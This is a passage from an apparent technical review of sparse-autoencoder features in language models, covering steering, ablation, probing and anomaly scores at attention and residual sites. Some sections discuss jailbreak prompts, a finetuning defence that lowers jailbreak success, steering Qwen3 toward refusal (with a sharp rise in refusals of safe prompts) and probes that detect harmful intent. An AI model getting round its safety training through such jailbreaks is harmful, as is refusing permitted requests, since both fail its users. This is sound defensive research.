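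With a residual dictionary, finding a "main subject" feature active at the token the head attends to is not enough to support the same claim, because dozens of other features are active there too. The claim also needs a large term for that feature in the expansion, a smaller one at the competing tokens, and an intervention that changes the feature only in that head's keys. Deleting the feature from the residual stream would also change the values and everything computed from them.

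Negative claims are no more reliable, because when no feature pair explains an attention score, the cause may be token position, a bias term or something the dictionary missed.

Evidence from one type of prompt doesn't show what a head does in general, whichever kind of SAE is used. Heads can behave quite differently on broad text and on specific datasets, according to the introduction to HeadVis, an Anthropic tool for inspecting heads published in the Transformer Circuits Thread. Kamath and colleagues therefore name heads only for their role on the prompt under study. To call a head a "subject finder", an analyst would have to check what it attends to on ordinary text, including sentences with no relative clause.

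## Probing and steering with features from different sites

Researchers also use SAE features to change a model's behaviour (steering) and to detect a property of the text from the model's activations (probing). An analyst can intervene on a feature by adding more of its direction to the activation or by ablating the amount already there. Adding a direction has much the same effect at the attention output as in the residual stream, but the effect of ablating a feature can differ greatly between the two sites.

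### Adding a direction

Suppose an analyst adds $\alpha d$ to the projected attention output $a_t$. The residual stream that reaches the MLP is then

$$r_t + (a_t + \alpha d) = r^{\text{mid}}_t + \alpha d ,$$

which is what it would be if the analyst had added $\alpha d$ to the stream just before the MLP. With a dictionary trained before $W_O$, the direction that enters the stream is $W_O d$. Most residual dictionaries read the stream after the whole block, and a direction added there skips that block's MLP. Otherwise, a steering comparison between the two sites compares directions, since an analyst can add a direction from either dictionary at the same point.

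Gemma 2 is an exception because it normalises the attention output before adding it to the stream. If the normalisation scaled every vector to length 1, an output of $(3, 4)$ would contribute $(0.6, 0.8)$. Adding 5 to the first coordinate before normalisation gives $(8, 4)$, which becomes about $(0.89, 0.45)$. The first coordinate rises by only 0.29, and the second falls by 0.35. A larger addition cannot push the first coordinate above 1, and it shrinks the rest of the layer's output further. An analyst can avoid this by adding the direction after the normalisation.

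The scale of the addition also needs care, because the same multiple of a feature's maximum activation can add different amounts at the two sites. If a feature's activation peaks at 1 in the attention dictionary and at 4 in the residual one, steering at five times the maximum adds 5 units to the attention output and 20 to the residual stream.

### Ablating a feature

Suppose earlier layers added 3 units along a concept's direction, this attention layer added 1 more, and each dictionary has one feature that captures the concept perfectly.

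| Intervention | Units left in the stream |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Ablate the attention feature | 3 |
| Ablate the residual feature | 0 |
| Set the attention feature to 10 | 13 |
| Set the residual feature to 10 | 10 |

A real residual dictionary might remove less than 4 units, because it may split the concept across features or leave some of it in the error term.

Ablating attention features one at a time can produce false negatives. For example, four attention layers might each write 1 unit of a concept to the residual stream, in a model that shows a behaviour whenever the stream holds at least 2 units. Ablating the feature in any one layer leaves 3 units, so the behaviour persists. The analyst may conclude that all four features are irrelevant, although together they supply the whole concept.

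Ablating the residual-stream feature can lead to the opposite mistake. It removes all 4 units and the behaviour disappears, so the analyst may conclude that this layer computes the concept, even though three quarters of it came from earlier layers. The experiment shows only that the model uses the information after this point. To find where the concept comes from, the analyst has to measure how much each layer writes along the feature's direction, or ablate the concept's attention and MLP features at several layers together.

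### Steering Qwen3 towards refusal

He and colleagues, who trained the Qwen3-Instruct dictionaries, used them to make the 1.7B and 4B models refuse requests. They steered with a single residual-stream feature per model, at layer 18 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one. They chose the features as follows:

1. At each layer, and at several token positions after the instruction, subtract the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean on harmful ones.
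2. Choose the direction whose removal leaves the fewest refusals of harmful requests. It must also cause some refusals when added on harmless requests, barely change the predictions on those requests when removed, and come from the first 80% of layers. This fixes the layer.
3. Run the model on a request for help with hacking, followed by a refusal, and list the features active on at least five tokens of the refusal.
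4. Try each of these features and keep the most effective one.

They added the feature's decoder direction at every token position except the first, and counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". The prompts came from XSTest (which tests for unnecessary refusals), WildGuard, and a mixture of Alpaca instructions and harmful requests from four other collections. There were 2,000 safe prompts and 1,526 unsafe ones.

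| Model and prompts | Safe prompts refused: before → after steering | Unsafe prompts refused: before → after steering |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, XSTest | 4.4% → 9.6% | 59.5% → 76.0% |
| 1.7B, WildGuard | 4.3% → 18.3% | 26.3% → 40.1% |
| 1.7B, mixture | 0.9% → 10.6% | 41.7% → 66.7% |
| 4B, XSTest | 3.2% → 51.6% | 68.5% → 95.0% |
| 4B, WildGuard | 4.4% → 30.7% | 40.5% → 54.9% |
| 4B, mixture | 0.8% → 28.5% | 76.0% → 93.0% |

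The stated aim was to cause refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, and the feature clearly does this. It would make a poor safety measure for the 4B model, which became worse at separating the two on all three datasets. On XSTest, the gap between its refusal rates for unsafe and safe prompts fell from 65 percentage points to 43.

Adding a random feature instead brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to zero. The direction therefore matters, but an addition of this size can also disrupt the model. Counting phrases doesn't distinguish a harmful answer from nonsense. Refusals of unsafe prompts peaked at a coefficient of about 0.3 to 0.5 and fell sharply at higher values. He and colleagues picked that range from results on the same three datasets, so the rates in the table are probably close to the best case.

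The table of results also omits an important baseline: steering with the direction from step 2, which controls refusal without an SAE. The study therefore shows that an SAE feature can steer these models, but not that it does so better than a simple difference of means. More generally, the AxBench benchmark (2025) reported that even simple baselines outperform SAEs at steering, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform such baselines.

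He and colleagues did not steer with their attention dictionaries, which had recovered the models' performance less well than their residual-stream dictionaries. Other recent steering work also uses the residual stream, including *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), on sycophancy, and *CircuitSteer* (2026), which steers at several layers.

### Using several residual dictionaries together

To edit features at several depths, an analyst may have to splice several residual dictionaries into one forward pass. The earlier dictionaries then distort the activations that the later ones receive, so the later ones get inputs unlike those they were trained on. The dictionaries also use much of their capacity to represent the same content, because the residual stream carries it from layer to layer.

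Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, remove the predictable part before training. For selected layers with activations $h_1, h_2, \dots$, they fit a linear map with an offset from each layer to the next, and train the later SAE only on the remainder:

$$u_{m+1} = h_{m+1} - (A_m h_m + c_m), \qquad \hat{h}_{m+1} = A_m \hat{h}_m + c_m + \hat{u}_{m+1} .$$

When they splice in all the dictionaries at once, they compute the prediction from the earlier reconstruction $\hat{h}_m$. Suppose an activation is 5 at the first selected layer and the blocks in between add 2, so the later activation should be 7. If the first dictionary outputs 4 instead of 5, the later activation is 6. An ordinary SAE gets this 6 as its input. With $A_m = 1$ and $c_m = 0$, the prediction is 4, so the new SAE gets $6 - 4 = 2$, the same input it would have had without the error. The original error of 1 remains,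 but the second dictionary doesn't add to it.

This brings residual dictionaries closer to attention and MLP dictionaries. If the selected layers are adjacent and $A_m$ is the identity and $c_m$ is zero, then the remainder is the sum of one block's attention and MLP outputs.

On Gemma 2 9B, Poduval and colleagues replaced the residual stream at four to seven layers, with 160 active features per dictionary. Ordinary dictionaries raised the loss by 1.59 to 2.37, depending on layer spacing, and the new ones raised it by 0.74 to 1.09. A rise of 0.74 roughly halves the probability of the correct token. When each new dictionary received the clean activation instead of one altered by earlier reconstructions, the loss rose by only 0.03 to 0.06. In that test, the last reconstruction overwrites the whole stream, so errors from the earlier ones never reach the output. Most of the loss increase in the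 first test therefore comes from errors passed between layers.

Errors accumulate when several layers are replaced together, so Poduval and colleagues compared the damage from joint replacement with the sum of the damage from replacing each layer alone. For ordinary dictionaries on Pythia-1.4B, the joint damage was much smaller than the sum, particularly with few active features. This could happen if two dictionaries drop the same detail, because the sum includes that loss twice. For the new dictionaries, the joint damage was closer to the sum once at least 80 features were active, which makes the effect of joint edits easier to predict.

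The comparison gives the new method some advantage because each of its reconstructions builds on the previous ones. At the fourth selected layer, it can use up to 640 active features, compared with 160 for an ordinary dictionary. Even so, the new dictionaries explained less variance on Pythia (78% to 86%, compared with 82% to 90%). In the joint run on that model, they did better only with 160 or more active features, and ordinary dictionaries did better when very few were active.

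The new features were usually better for probing. On Gemma, a probe using five of them reached 90.1% accuracy, compared with 86.5% for one using five ordinary features. They were usually worse for making a classifier ignore a misleading attribute by ablating the features associated with it. Poduval and colleagues suggest that joint ablation may also remove useful information. All of these experiments used the residual stream.

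### Choosing features to intervene on

Analysts often choose features for steering by how closely the features' activations follow a behaviour. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), for example, ranks residual features by the difference between their average activation on text that shows the behaviour and on neutral text. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that scores like this generally don't determine what an intervention will do.

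The earlier example of 3 units and 1 unit shows one reason. Suppose the layers always write the concept in that proportion, and the model's output rises by 1 for each unit in the stream. Whenever the attention feature's activation rises by 1, the stream gains 4 units and the output rises by 4. A regression of the output on the attention feature therefore has a slope of 4, but adding 1 unit through that feature raises the output by only 1. For the residual feature, the slope and the effect of adding 1 unit are both 1. Both features correlate perfectly with the output, so this difference can't be detected from the correlations.

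Guo and colleagues call this an omitted-variable error. They also prove, more generally, that ordinary prompts show how the output changes only along the directions in which activations naturally vary, while an edit can move an activation outside those directions. The remedy is to multiply the change an intervention makes to the activation by the gradient of the output, the same kind of estimate that Marks and colleagues used to find circuits. Guo and colleagues average this product over prompts and call it the intervention's attribution.

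Guo and colleagues tested this with one residual dictionary in each of four models (GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B) on tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. For features chosen by a standard discovery method, the median attribution was only 3% to 5% of the coefficient from a linear regression. When ablating a single feature had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of that effect in 91% to 97% of cases, and the regression did so in 17% to 35%. The regression did worse than guessing partly because it uses only the last token position. It predicts no change for a feature that is inactive there, which they counted as a wrong prediction.

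Attribution was also better for choosing features. In 16 of 28 comparisons across the four models, it ranked the feature with the largest steering effect first. The discovery score did so in 3 and the regression coefficient in 1. But the gradient describes the effect of small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered at five times a feature's maximum activation, the actual effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half. At that strength, testing the intervention directly is more reliable than using the prediction.

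The mathematics applies equally to attention dictionaries, although the experiments didn't include any. An analyst could use it to find attention features whose correlation with a behaviour comes mostly from the outputs of other layers.

### SAE features and linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier trained directly on a model's activations. An SAE probe is trained on the values of a few SAE features. Since these values are computed from the same activations, they can't contain more information about the label. An SAE probe could still generalise better if its features correspond to meaningful concepts, particularly when there is little training data.

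In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes trained on sparse autoencoder features on 113 classification tasks. They used Gemma 2 9B's residual stream (hidden states) at layer 20, at the last token of each prompt. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations.

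The researchers then tested whether adding SAE probes to the baselines improved results when the best method for each task was picked on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes didn't help with scarce or unbalanced data either. Validation scores are unreliable when training data is mislabelled, so for that case the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again found no advantage.

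Eight more tests changed the text between training and testing, for example by translating it. SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression, even when a suitable feature existed. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and the dictionary had a feature for mentions of living rooms. On the altered text, a probe using only the most relevant feature did better than one using eight features, so some of the extra features had probably captured accidental patterns in the training data.

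*SynthSAEBench* (2026) found a similar gap on synthetic activations, where the true features are known. Linear probes detected these features with an average F1 of 0.97, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. The gap is therefore unlikely to come only from noisy labels or badly chosen tasks.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave a similar result as a reason for deprioritising fundamental research on SAEs in 2025. SAE probes had done worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, especially on kinds of prompts absent from the training data. The team recommends the residual-stream dictionaries from Gemma Scope 2 for steering and other work on behavioural traits.

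Probing favours supervised methods because the researcher already knows what to look for and has labels for it. These results are weaker evidence of how useful SAEs are for discovering concepts nobody had thought to label, such as the role of "and" that Kissane and colleagues found.

### Extra features on unfamiliar text

A monitor can also use a dictionary without choosing particular features. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested whether unusual inputs activate more features than ordinary ones. They trained a small GPT-2 model on simple stories without typos, then added typos to the text. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30% more distinct features were active in the residual stream at layer 6.

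They combine reconstruction error with the activation of rare features in one score:

$$E(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{s} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,\log\frac{1 - p_i}{p_i} .$$

Here $s$ is the median error on the SAE's training data, and $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ is active there. A feature active on half of the training examples adds nothing, while one active on 1% adds 4.6 times its activation. With typos in half the words, the average score rose from 528 to 569.

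Suresh and colleagues describe the additional features as spurious concepts that the model infers. But the dictionary, like the model, was trained on clean stories without typos, so some of the extra features may come from the encoder's response to an unusual vector and have no role in the model's computation. In Llama 3.1 8B, typos also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and increased the number of active features at layer 19 of the residual stream. This doesn't show that the features caused the errors. A better test would be to ablate them and check whether accuracy recovers.

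The researchers also examined about 9,900 jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to ignore its safety training. Of the 100 features most correlated with success, an average of 10.2 were active at the last token of successful prompts, compared with 5.3 for unsuccessful ones. A difference is expected because they chose those features for their correlation with success, but successful prompts also had more active features overall.

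Suresh and colleagues then finetuned the attention layers before layer 19 so that successful jailbreaks produced feature activations closer to the average for failed ones. On new prompts, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%, while MMLU accuracy dropped by 0.09%. But the finetuning changes many features at once, so this result doesn't show that the extra features were responsible. Training on the raw activations with the same objective would show whether the SAE is needed.

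### How to compare the sites

No published work seems to compare attention and residual dictionaries on steering or probing. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) used dictionaries for the head outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, but they studied whether a dictionary still works after pruning removes half of the model's weights. Suresh and colleagues mention results for attention blocks, but these concern which examples to use for finetuning. The study of words with two meanings compared only the strongest feature at each site and did not train a probe.

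A steering comparison would be simplest in a model such as Llama or Qwen3, which doesn't normalise the attention output. A researcher could take a feature for the same concept from each dictionary, scale both directions to the same length in the residual stream, and add each one separately at the same point. Any difference in behaviour, or in side effects on unrelated text, would then come from the directions. Comparing each feature with a difference-in-means direction from the same site would show whether either SAE improves on a simpler method. A researcher comparing ablations should also report how much of the concept each one removes.

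Comparing SAE probes across sites also requires a linear probe on the raw activations at each site. Suppose the linear probe reaches 95% accuracy on the residual stream and 75% on the attention output, while the SAE probes reach 88% and 73%. The residual dictionary is the better detector, but the attention dictionary preserves more of the information a linear probe can recover at its own site. The attention dictionary's lower accuracy is mostly due to the attention layer, which moved less of the relevant information to that token.
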